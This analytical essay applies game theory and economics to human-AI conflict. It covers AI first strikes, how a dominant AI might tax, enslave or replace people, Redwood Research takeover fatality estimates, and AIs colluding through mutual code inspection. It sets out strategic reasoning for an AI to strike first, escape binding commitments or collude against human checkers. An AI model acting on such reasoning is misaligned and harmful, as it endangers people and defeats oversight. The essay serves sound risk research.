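An AI that expects a preventive attack may decide to strike first. Fearon compares such situations to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

An advantage from surprise rules out a stable deal when it is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 10% chance if humans do. Suppose also that war would destroy value equal to 0.1 of the total at stake for the AI and 0.2 for humans. The AI will accept no less than 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the total, since it could attack first. Humans will concede no more than 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, since they could attack first too. No division meets both limits, because the advantage of surprise is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and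 the combined losses are only 0.3.

Fearon doubted that the advantage of a surprise attack had by itself caused many wars between states. European governments in 1914 thought it very important to strike first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle, because they narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. The advantage could be larger between people and an AI if people could disable the AI with a single switch, or if it could disable their communications in seconds.

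*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler game, in which humans either trust an AI or act against it first. If the AI would gain by attacking humans who trusted it, and the humans know this, conflict is the only equilibrium.

### Gradual growth and sudden jumps

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. Scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have observed in AI training, predict that models will improve as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AIs may also help to build better AIs, which could make progress faster and faster.

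Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady improvement, and scaling laws on their own suggest steady improvement. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises from 30% to 80% in ten yearly steps of 5 percentage points. Humans can expect 0.5 by fighting this year and 0.45 by fighting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI can keep the peace by giving them 0.95 of the prize this year, even if it offers them no more than it must next year, because

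0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5.

The same calculation gives humans 0.90 in the second year, 0.85 in the third and 0.50 in the tenth. After that they can expect nothing from a war, so the AI can take everything without a fight. Gradual growth preserves peace in this example, but not the humans' share. More patient humans, with a discount factor of 0.95, would fight at the start unless the AI's power grew about half as fast.

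The same reasoning applies when the two sides bargain over a source of power. The Finns refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because they expected him to use the advantage to demand more. An AI that asked for computing power might be refused for the same reason. Powell describes a later result by Fearon in which the two sides never fight as long as each small concession only slightly changes the odds of winning. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a lot. In Powell's version, if war would destroy 30% of the prize, a concession would have to change the odds by at least 43 percentage points to make war certain.

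This result weakens Goldstein's argument about an AI's right to improve itself. He thinks there is no obvious compromise because any limited improvement brings a limited shift in power, but limited shifts are the kind bargaining can handle. People could grant computing power in small amounts and watch what happens after each. Control of an off-switch is harder to divide, like a mountain pass, but people might still share it by requiring several parties to agree before anyone could use it.

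Small grants would not help if the AI could turn a little extra computing power into a sudden breakthrough. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. An AI might prefer such a limit to a preventive war. Fearon observes that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. If the AI in the earlier example limited its future chance of winning to 55% instead of 80%, it could later accept 0.45 and leave humans 0.55, which is more than they can expect from fighting now. It might still press for more, but a peaceful outcome would be possible. Without the limit, it faces a preventive war worth only 0.2 to it.

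### Who would enforce the promise?

A court or an international body might keep the peace between humans and an AI, as a sheriff could between the gunslingers. It would have to remain strong enough to punish the AI after the AI's power had grown. Mohseni argues that if humans can no longer enforce a law, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI. People would then need to know whether that other AI cared about them, or whether the constraint would last.

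Mohseni recommends that people build devices to bind an AI while they can still halt its development, because they will get worse terms if they negotiate later. But a device must keep binding the AI even if the AI becomes better at escaping it than its designers were at building it. Bostrom suggested that an AI could make keeping its promises a final goal. This would solve the problem if people could verify the change and be sure it was permanent.

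A deal can fail because one side can't convince the other that it will keep its promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem between states developing AI. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse that advantage, so that the rival doesn't attack first. An AI seeking a deal with humans would face a similar problem, because a misaligned AI that plans to break its promise could send the same reassuring messages. A convincing signal would have to be something that such an AI would not want to do, such as giving humans lasting control of chip factories it could not replace.

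Both sides need less trust to reach a deal when they would lose more from a war. If trade protected by legal rights were worth an extra 0.1 to each side and a war would end it, the total loss from fighting would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, just enough to match the shift in power in the earlier example. The effect would disappear if the AI stopped needing what people sold.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also asks what would happen after a war began. Each side could fight a limited war, perhaps to get better terms, or a total war to disable the other completely. He models the choice as a stag hunt, with the AI's payoff listed first.

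| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to fight a total war.

Human enemies often rely on focal points to decide where to stop. They may refrain from crossing a river or using nuclear weapons because each expects the other to recognise the same limit. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could spare in return for the safety of their own. Some of its data centres might be in human cities, so it would be hard to attack the AI without killing many people.

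There may be more common ground than this suggests. Humans and AIs would both depend on power stations and communication cables, and could recognise a rule against attacking them. The prospect of a war without limits also gives both sides more reason to make a deal beforehand. If a total war would inflict losses of 0.3 on the AI and 0.4 on humans, and the AI had a 30% chance of victory, the bargaining range would run from 0 to 0.7. But if the deal failed for another reason, the resulting war would be much worse.

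Goldstein proposes creating focal points by separating civilian AIs from military ones and by publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of computers, so that both sides would know what they would lose by attacking. The list would deter an AI only if it valued those computers, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, with borders both sides could recognise. A territory would make it easier to limit a war, but it would also give the AIs a secure place to grow stronger, and people might attack to prevent that.

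## How would an AI too strong to punish treat humans?

An AI that had achieved dominance would have no reason to fear courts, armies or the consequences of breaking a treaty. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that it still wouldn't necessarily take everything people own and cause their deaths as a result, though people often assume it would. Even a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight may gain more by leaving people able to go on producing, if they produce something it wants.

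Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which needs zinc that people own. He begins with people who can punish the AI and then removes their defences one at a time.

### When people can punish theft

The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and people can then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI does best if it steals without being punished, and worst if people punish it. Suppose people lose 10 from a theft. If they would lose 4 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, so the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 15, they do better to accept the theft, so the AI steals. Even a severe penalty won't deter the AI if it knows that people would not impose it.

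Thompson concludes that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. But his model covers only a single encounter. People who expected many thefts might punish one to discourage the next, even if doing so left them worse off in that instance.

### When people can move away

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring regions. People cannot stop the local AI from stealing their zinc, but they can move some of their production to a rival's region. If the local AI takes everything, they leave and never return. A patient AI therefore does better to "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by stealing less.

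People gain from this market only if a rival would steal less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but the AIs could also agree to steal equally or close their borders. People who flee can take their skills and some of their machines, but not the mines.

### When one AI rules everyone

Hobbes's conqueror spared those who submitted because he could use their labour and obedience. The economist Mancur Olson worked out how much such a ruler would take from his subjects, and Thompson applies Olson's theory to an AI whose subjects have nowhere else to go.

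In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson explained this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). People have little reason to produce anything that the next bandit will take, but a bandit who settles down and takes a predictable part of each harvest gives them a reason to plant, and ends up with more himself.

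Such a ruler has an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in what its subjects produce. This gives it reason to take only part of their output, keep other thieves away, and pay for public works that raise output. Olson compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though ranchers also slaughter them.

#### How patient the AI must be

Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything now, T what it gets each year by taxing, and s the smaller amount it gets each year after it has ruined people's ability or willingness to produce. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

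T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose taking everything yields 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 30 a year. The AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and taking everything 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything 110. The same formula applies to an AI whose subjects can flee, where s is what it can still collect after they leave.

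Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But how far ahead a ruler plans also depends on how secure it is. If an AI cared about next year as much as this one but saw a 25% chance each year that a rival would overthrow it, its effective discount factor would be 0.75, and it would take everything. Olson thought that insecure kings and dictators often behaved like this. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. Olson remarked that a king's subjects could therefore be sincere when they wished him a long life.

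#### How much it would take

Even a patient and secure ruler would be harsh. Olson's autocrat raises taxes until any further increase would discourage so much work that revenue would fall. If people would produce 100 units without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduced their output by 1 unit, the AI would collect the most at a tax rate of 50%. Output would fall to 50 units, with 25 going to the AI and 25 to its subjects. An AI that could watch every worker might get more by setting quotas and taking everything above what people needed to stay alive.

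It would also spend too little on things that people need. If it took a third of all output, it would build a dam that added four dollars of output for each dollar spent, but not one that added two, because it would get back only 67 cents on the dollar.

Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people. He argues that a patient owner would still give them food, healthcare and education if this raised the value of their work over time. His argument implies that the owner would avoid cruelty that brings no profit, but it gives the owner no reason to support people who are too old or ill to work.

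People would produce more if they trusted the AI not to raise its demands, so Thompson suggests it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share. Olson doubted that autocrats can do this convincingly, since no judge can overrule them. He found no long line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected property and contracts. Bostrom's idea of a verified commitment might make an AI more credible than a king, but people living under a superintelligence would have difficulty checking it.

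Olson's theory also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao, who both stayed in one place and ruled for decades, were not profit-maximisers. A paperclip maximiser fits the theory better than Stalin did, because paperclips take resources to make. An AI whose training had given it strong preferences about how people should live might fit no better than Stalin.

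#### Short-sighted AIs

Some researchers have proposed making AIs short-sighted to discourage them from seeking power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that became powerful anyway would be the kind of ruler that takes everything at once.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to favour short-sightedness. Impatient AIs would care less about taking over, especially if much of the value would be gone by the time they succeeded, and they would be more willing to accept deals from humans. This is compatible with Thompson's warning, which concerns an AI that already has power, while Redwood Research is describing one that is deciding whether to seek it. Suppose short-sightedness cut the chance of a takeover from 20% to 5% but raised the chance that a takeover would ruin people from 50% to 90%. The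 overall risk of ruin would fall from 10% to 4.5%. Thompson's warning matters most if short-sightedness does little to prevent takeovers.

### When the AI has one chance to take

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future revenue to protect, so it steals any stock of zinc it finds. People can respond by keeping no stock, producing only what they need themselves, and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance.

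The AI must then decide whether the zinc is worth the wait. Suppose the purchase would be worth 40 to it on delivery, and it could get 30 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if its discount factor for the waiting period is at least 30/40, or 0.75. People deliver because the AI would otherwise return and take what little they have. A less patient AI leaves them alone, and they live at subsistence level.

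Thompson adapted this model from a historical case. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape with whatever they stole, while the villagers who produced these goods rarely travelled far. Villagers therefore left rubber uncollected and elephants unhunted until a trader had paid. They often took payment in goods they would soon use up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so the trader could not come back and seize the payment. Once villagers owed a trader goods, he had a reason to protect them from other caravans.

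Credit gave people much less protection from traders who wanted slaves, because a village could delay collecting rubber but its inhabitants were always there to be taken. Leeson finds few mentions of these credit agreements in the first half of the century, when the slave trade was more important, and many in the second half. Villages whose wealth was mostly slaves and livestock also demanded tribute from visiting traders. Tribute from peaceful traders helped cover the losses that violent ones caused.

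People could likewise refuse to mine zinc for a superintelligence, but they could not stop it from taking land, sunlight or the atoms in their bodies. The AI might also threaten to kill anyone who stopped working, an option Thompson's model leaves out.

### Would human work stay worth having?

According to Thompson, the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But all four of his cases assume that people produce something the AI wants. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, as Salib and Goldstein did when they argued that trade could continue.

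An AI that could build substitutes for people would have another option. The extension that follows is not in Thompson's paper, but it uses the same numbers as the tax example above. Suppose the AI can replace people with machines for a single payment of 50, and the machines yield 35 a year from the start, compared with 30 from taxing people. Replacement is better than taxation when

35/(1 − δ) − 50 > 30/(1 − δ).

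This simplifies to 5/(1 − δ) > 50, and so δ > 0.9.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **110** | 60 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 157 | **200** | 183 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 600 | **650** |

Patience protected people in Thompson's model, but in this one they keep their place only if the AI's discount factor is between about 0.78 and 0.9. A less patient AI robs them, and a more patient one replaces them.

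People are worse off if the AI can seize their property and spend half of it on the machines. Even if the machines took a year to start working, the AI would gain 50 in the first year and 35 in each later year. Taxation would bring in only 30 a year, so the AI would never choose it. People would be much safer if the machines yielded less than human workers.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Human work keeps some value because it saves computation that is useful elsewhere. But wages cannot exceed the cost of the computation needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At those figures, eight billion people would supply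 less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computation.

Comparative advantage does not prevent this. If AIs did some essential tasks and people did the rest, the AIs' output would keep growing while people's stayed the same, and the human tasks would limit the growth of the whole economy. AIs would therefore take on every task that growth depended on, even if people kept doing some of them too.

To profit from keeping people, a ruler also needs their work to be worth more than the resources they use. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. Land and energy are limited, and a large enough population of AIs could bid up their price until a day's wages no longer covered a day's food. Epoch AI points out that people could still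 live well on dividends or welfare payments, but a dominant AI would not have to pay either. If a worker produced 10 units of value a year for the AI but used land and energy that would earn it 12 elsewhere, the AI would lose 2 units a year by keeping the worker alive.

Olson's theory has the same limit. He noted that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

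### Trade or conquest

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts the logic of comparative advantage but denies that it protects the weak. In his example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia, the more productive country, needs 26 hours of labour without trade and 25 with it. Sylvania needs 50 hours without trade and 45 with it.

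The calculation assumes both countries will continue to exist and keep what they own. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If it could easily seize Sylvania's land, and the land would save it more than an hour, conquest would be the better choice. Yudkowsky gives two real examples. Comparative advantage did not keep horses out of the glue factory once people had cars, because a horse's work was not always worth the hay it ate. It also did not stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land, even though they could have left them the land and gotten rich by trading with them.

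Other encounters between strong and weak societies suggest that how the stronger side treated the weaker depended largely on what it wanted. British settlers in south-eastern Australia wanted pasture, and they killed Aboriginal people or drove them off the land. On cattle stations in the north, where other workers were scarce, owners depended on Aboriginal stockmen and often let their families stay, though many paid the stockmen only in rations.

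In Mexico and Peru, the Spanish wanted tribute, silver and labour, so they left many native communities in place to supply them. The population still collapsed, largely because of disease. In 1542 the Spanish Crown tried to limit what colonists could demand from native workers, partly for moral reasons and partly because it had a longer-term interest in the population than the colonists did. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who came to enforce the new laws.

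Rulers who live on taxes can also ruin the people they tax. The East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. When a famine killed at least a million people a few years later, the Company kept collecting them. Many of its officials hoped to make a fortune quickly and go home, so they had little stake in the province's future.

Caribbean sugar plantations are a grim test of whether a rational slave-owner protects his workers. While the Atlantic slave trade continued, many planters thought it cheaper to buy newly captured Africans than to keep enslaved families healthy enough to raise children. Britain banned the trade in 1807, which made workers harder to replace and gave planters in its colonies more reason to keep them alive. This fits the replacement model, in which a self-interested owner protects workers only while replacing them is expensive.

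Comparisons with human conquerors have limits. Conquerors often needed local allies, as Cortés did in Mexico, and churches or public opinion at home sometimes restrained them. A dominant AI might need no allies and answer to nobody.

### The cost of sparing people

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that an AI with no use for people might still leave them alone because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault can easily afford but won't send unless he wants to.

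Redwood Research estimates that by keeping people alive, AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Delay would account for the largest part of this loss, though protecting people would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month. Redwood infers that an extremely slight wish to keep people alive could be enough to stop that expansion from killing them.

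Both agree that an AI with no concern for people and no outside reason to spare them would let them die. But an AI that valued human survival even a billionth as much as everything else it could have would leave the gap for sunlight. People's chances therefore depend on how likely a misaligned AI is to care about them even slightly.

Affection can protect those who are no longer useful. *but why would the ai kill us* notes that the remaining horses are here because some people enjoy having them around, but adds that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people that way. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, suggesting that training on human writing might give an AI the kind of concern that would stop most people from letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out. Humanity would then survive, but with no control over its future.

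An AI that cares slightly about humans might also keep them alive in a way few would choose. Redwood Research mentions an AI that boils the oceans and keeps people alive in a shelter, or scans their brains and runs them as software, which might use only a trillionth of its resources.

Redwood Research guesses that AIs that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 70% likely to have one strong enough to protect people from industrial expansion. It still expects around half of all people to die after a takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. One reason is that killing people might help the AIs win or keep power. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to save humanity would not accept a one percentage point lower chance of victory to do so.

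Competition among AIs could also make sparing humans a much greater sacrifice. An AI that already controls everything loses very little from a month's delay, but an AI racing its rivals for territory might lose most of its share in that month. All the AIs might prefer to leave Earth habitable, yet each would risk losing territory if it slowed down and the others didn't.

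## Would several powerful AIs set up a common ruler?

AIs in a race that used up a lot of their resources could all gain from a common ruler that made them stop. Hobbes thought frightened people would agree to obey one. AIs might reach such an agreement more easily than people, because they could examine one another's inner workings and build the ruler to a shared design. The result would be a singleton formed by agreement instead of conquest.

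### Why rivals might give up their weapons

Competition among powerful actors could end in two ways. If advanced AI makes growth very fast, an early leader could outgrow the rest by an overwhelming margin. If nobody pulls ahead and nobody can be sure of winning, the rivals have a reason to negotiate. They could permanently transfer their military power to a common enforcer that would guarantee each of them a share of what they had been competing for. The rivals could be governments that let AIs negotiate for them, or AIs acting for themselves.

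States would also save money by disarming together, but a commitment problem stops them, since a disarmed state would have to rely on its neighbours' promises not to attack. Groups of states have sometimes solved this by creating an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of military force. But the great powers have never all trusted an institution with enough force to restrain them.

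AIs could give each other assurances that human leaders cannot. They could inspect each other's weights, or keep a system's weights in joint custody so that neither party could run or change it alone. They could also train a successor together, each checking the other's contribution, and put it in charge of the weapons. A government's promise lasts only as long as later governments honour it, but an AI doesn't die or retire and could in principle follow the same rules indefinitely.

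All these methods can fail. One party might secretly sabotage the successor, and every inspection tool needs inspecting too. But the agreement only has to be better than continuing to compete. Suppose two equally strong AIs each spend a fifth of their resources on an arms race, which leaves each with 40% of the total instead of 50%. Let c be the chance that a rival cheats on a disarmament deal and takes everything. For an AI whose utility is linear in resources, the deal is worth 0.5 × (1 − c), which is more than the 0.4 it would get from the arms race if c is below 20%.

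The satiable AI from the earlier examples is harder to persuade because it values 40% of all resources almost as much as 50%. It would accept the deal only if c were below about 0.05%. If the arms race carried a 10% risk of a war that ruined both AIs, that limit would rise to about 10%. A satiable AI would therefore join mainly for safety, and only if the enforcer were less dangerous than the race.

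Human leaders might refuse to hand their weapons to a machine. But by then AIs may already run much of their armies and economies, and the AIs the leaders rely on would be recommending the deal. This makes an agreement more likely, but the leaders would find it hard to tell whether the advice served them or the AIs.

### Programs that read each other

Danielson's transparent agents could run one another's code but risked an endless loop. Game theorists later found ways to avoid this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that each player in an open-source game submits a program, which receives the other player's code before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

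*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example called CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of CliqueBot get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot is cheated and gets at most 1. Both players therefore keep CliqueBot, and they cooperate in a single round without a court or any future dealings.

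CliqueBot would defect against a partner that always cooperates if their code differed by one character. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. It can therefore cooperate with many different programs, and none of them can exploit it.

The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets its own copy, since each seems to need proof that the other has already found a proof. If a short enough proof existed that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Andrew Critch and his co-workers showed that the reasoning still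 works with proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough, so the two programs find the proof and cooperate.

Cooperation is still only one possible result, because two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium. Proving things about a short program is also far easier than proving them about a neural network with billions of weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate readers of an opponent's code when proofs are impractical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models could tell if a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model correctly judged about 88% of the 239 programs. But these programs were short, written by people, and contained no hidden goals.

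Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other, and found that the programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. The researchers treat this partly as a warning, because developers often use one AI to check another's work, and two AIs that understand each other well may collude. The transparency that would help AIs set up a common ruler could also help them work together against people.

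### How two AIs might bargain

Before AIs could set up a common ruler, they would have to agree on its instructions. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how such a negotiation could work and how it could fail. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AIs.

In the model, two AIs called Alice and Bob want the same resource, such as computing power, payment for AIs' work, or influence over the goals of a successor they train together. Before they bargain, each can commit to limits on how it will negotiate, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

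Alice can commit partially, for example by promising never to accept less than half and leaving everything else open, or by handing later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. She can also commit conditionally, by choosing a program that responds to Bob's. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree.

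Bargaining begins once each AI knows which program the other has chosen. Each program states its demand and its fallback if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. If Alice demands 50% and Bob demands 70%, each carries out its fallback, which could be to leave the resource alone or go to war.

DiGiovanni assumes that the AIs have no private information and that every commitment is fully credible. A war between Alice and Bob therefore can't result from a dispute about strength or from a broken promise. They fight because each made a firm commitment before knowing what the other would do.

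A simple game shows why powerful AIs might set up a common ruler. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can either insist on 70% or stay flexible. If both are flexible, they split it equally. If only one insists, it gets 70% and the other gets 30%. If both insist, they fight, and each ends up with the equivalent of 20%.

| | Bob insists on 70% | Bob stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice insists on 70%** | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 |
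| **Alice stays flexible** | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Alice does better by insisting if she thinks Bob is less than two-thirds likely to insist. If each AI puts the other's chance of insisting at 50%, both insist and war is certain. DiGiovanni does not assume that the AIs' beliefs about each other are accurate, so his model allows this kind of mistake. The AIs could still go to war with accurate beliefs, because in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each insists two-thirds of the time and 44% of disputes end in war.

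Whoever commits first has an advantage, provided the other finds out in time. If Bob learns that Alice has already committed to demanding 70%, his best response is to accept 30%. Alice therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before she has thought carefully. Bob can remove her advantage by avoiding learning what she has committed to, since a commitment he doesn't know about can't influence him. This is risky, because Alice might do the same.

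The AIs could reduce the risk of war through conditional commitments, such as a rule in each AI's program to renegotiate instead of fighting if their demands clash. If renegotiation always worked and gave each AI half, they would never go to war. But an unreliable rule could do harm, because it makes insisting less dangerous. If renegotiation succeeded only half the time, insisting would be better for each AI whatever the other did. Both would always insist, and they would fight over 50% of disputes, compared with 44% without the rule.

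DiGiovanni's model covers only two AIs at a time, so it leaves out reputation. An AI that expected to bargain with many others might avoid making unfair demands so that it keeps its partners, or fight over a small dispute to make the next rival give way.

### War before the deal, or a bad deal

Fear of a rival's growing power might start a preventive war before anyone could agree on a ruler. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that even a false belief in an imminent AI takeover could provoke such a war, which would be very destructive because several countries have nuclear weapons. Whether an agreement comes in time depends on whether AIs' ability to make deals improves faster than their ability to win wars.

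This danger is a reason to negotiate early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that rivals could make before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In its scenario without early deals, one great power eventually pulls ahead, by then it is too late to negotiate, and the losers end up with nothing.

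An early agreement could also make a bad outcome permanent. Each party's share would depend largely on its military power when the deal was made, and the enforcer would then protect those shares. If AIs were personally loyal to the leaders of the great powers, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's property. If misaligned AIs made the agreement for themselves, it might leave humans out entirely.

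The parties could limit the damage by giving the enforcer control only over weapons and leaving culture, trade and politics open to change. They would do this only if they wanted the future to remain open to change. A ruler who was certain of being right might prefer an enforcer that prevented anyone from ever changing their mind.

### One enforcer or many powers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an "AI Leviathan" in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). This would be a group of AIs acting as a common power to restrain any AI that tried to harm or exploit others. It would depend on a balance of power among its members, because it would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the rest together. Its members might also collude against the people they were supposed to protect.

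Hendrycks thought something like this might be necessary because competition would favour selfish AIs. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that his argument does not show that AIs will develop the drives for dominance found in evolved animals. Dog breeders select for obedience, and AI developers might do the same. But this comparison is less reassuring if AIs take over designing their successors.

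Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, wants many humans, institutions and AIs to hold one another in check, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution, instead of relying on a single enforcer. An AI that was small compared with everyone else would gain from keeping the rules, because they would let it trade with all the others. This works only while every member stays small, because an AI nearly as strong as the rest of the world would no longer need the rules. AIs might also become so good at making binding agreements with one another that they worked together better than people could.

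Eric Drexler proposes a similar order among states in *Coercive Cooperation*. Advanced AI could help them build strong defences and verify that these were not designed for attack, so no state would have to submit to a world government. In his illustrative payoffs, each of two states gets 95 if both choose defence. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek dominance, neither knows who will win.

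With these numbers, a state whose bid for dominance would yield either 100 or −100 needs a better than 97.5% chance of success to prefer the bid to peace, which yields 95. Even modest defences would prevent war. But in Drexler's payoffs, complete victory is only slightly better than peace, which makes the states' goals resource-satiable. An AI with linear utility would be much harder to deter, even if peace gave it half of everything.

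Drexler thinks the main obstacles are that leaders don't realise such defences are possible, that military institutions expect one side to lose, and that neither side trusts the other. He suggests that a state that understands the opportunity could press its rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. The rival would need to be able to tell this from ordinary coercion, so the proposed defences would have to be open to inspection.

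### Experiments with artificial rulers

Researchers have tried to reproduce Hobbes's account with computer agents. In Long's Civilization Game, four simple learning agents moved around a grid of 16 squares. On its turn, each agent earned a point for every square it owned. An agent that invaded another's square gained 10 points, and the victim lost 25. When a majority voted for the sovereign, all four had to stay on their own land and farm until the next vote, and all received a bonus. If the vote failed, those who had voted for the sovereign lost 10 points.

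Over 250,000 steps, invasions fell to about zero among the agents Long had modified, while ordinary learning agents improved slowly and erratically. The comparison favoured the modified agents because the ordinary ones received the sovereign's bonus but could not learn from it. More importantly, the sovereign was a rule Long had written into the game. It had no interests and could not abuse its power, so the agents only had to learn to accept it.

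*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tried something similar with GPT-3.5, an early language model. The standard simulation had nine agents, each with 10 units of land and 2 of food. The agents ate one unit of food a day and could farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbery victim could resist or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection, and brought its own subordinates with it.

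All four runs with the standard settings ended with a single ruler, in one case after 21 days. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, the agents' behaviour changed sharply once a ruler emerged.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

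The rules made this outcome likely. Concessions were permanent and subordinates followed their superior, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. The rules also barred subordinates from resisting their superiors, which explains part of the fall in resistance. The fall in robbery attempts is more informative, since a ruler could still rob. But each agent had submitted to a robber because it expected to lose, which is closer to Hobbes's sovereignty by conquest than to a negotiated agreement.

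The result also depended on the model's settings. Agents with longer memories tended to reach a single ruler sooner, perhaps because they remembered their defeats. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable responses, the agents only robbed and resisted. No agent donated anything in any run, as expected, since their instructions told them to be self-interested.

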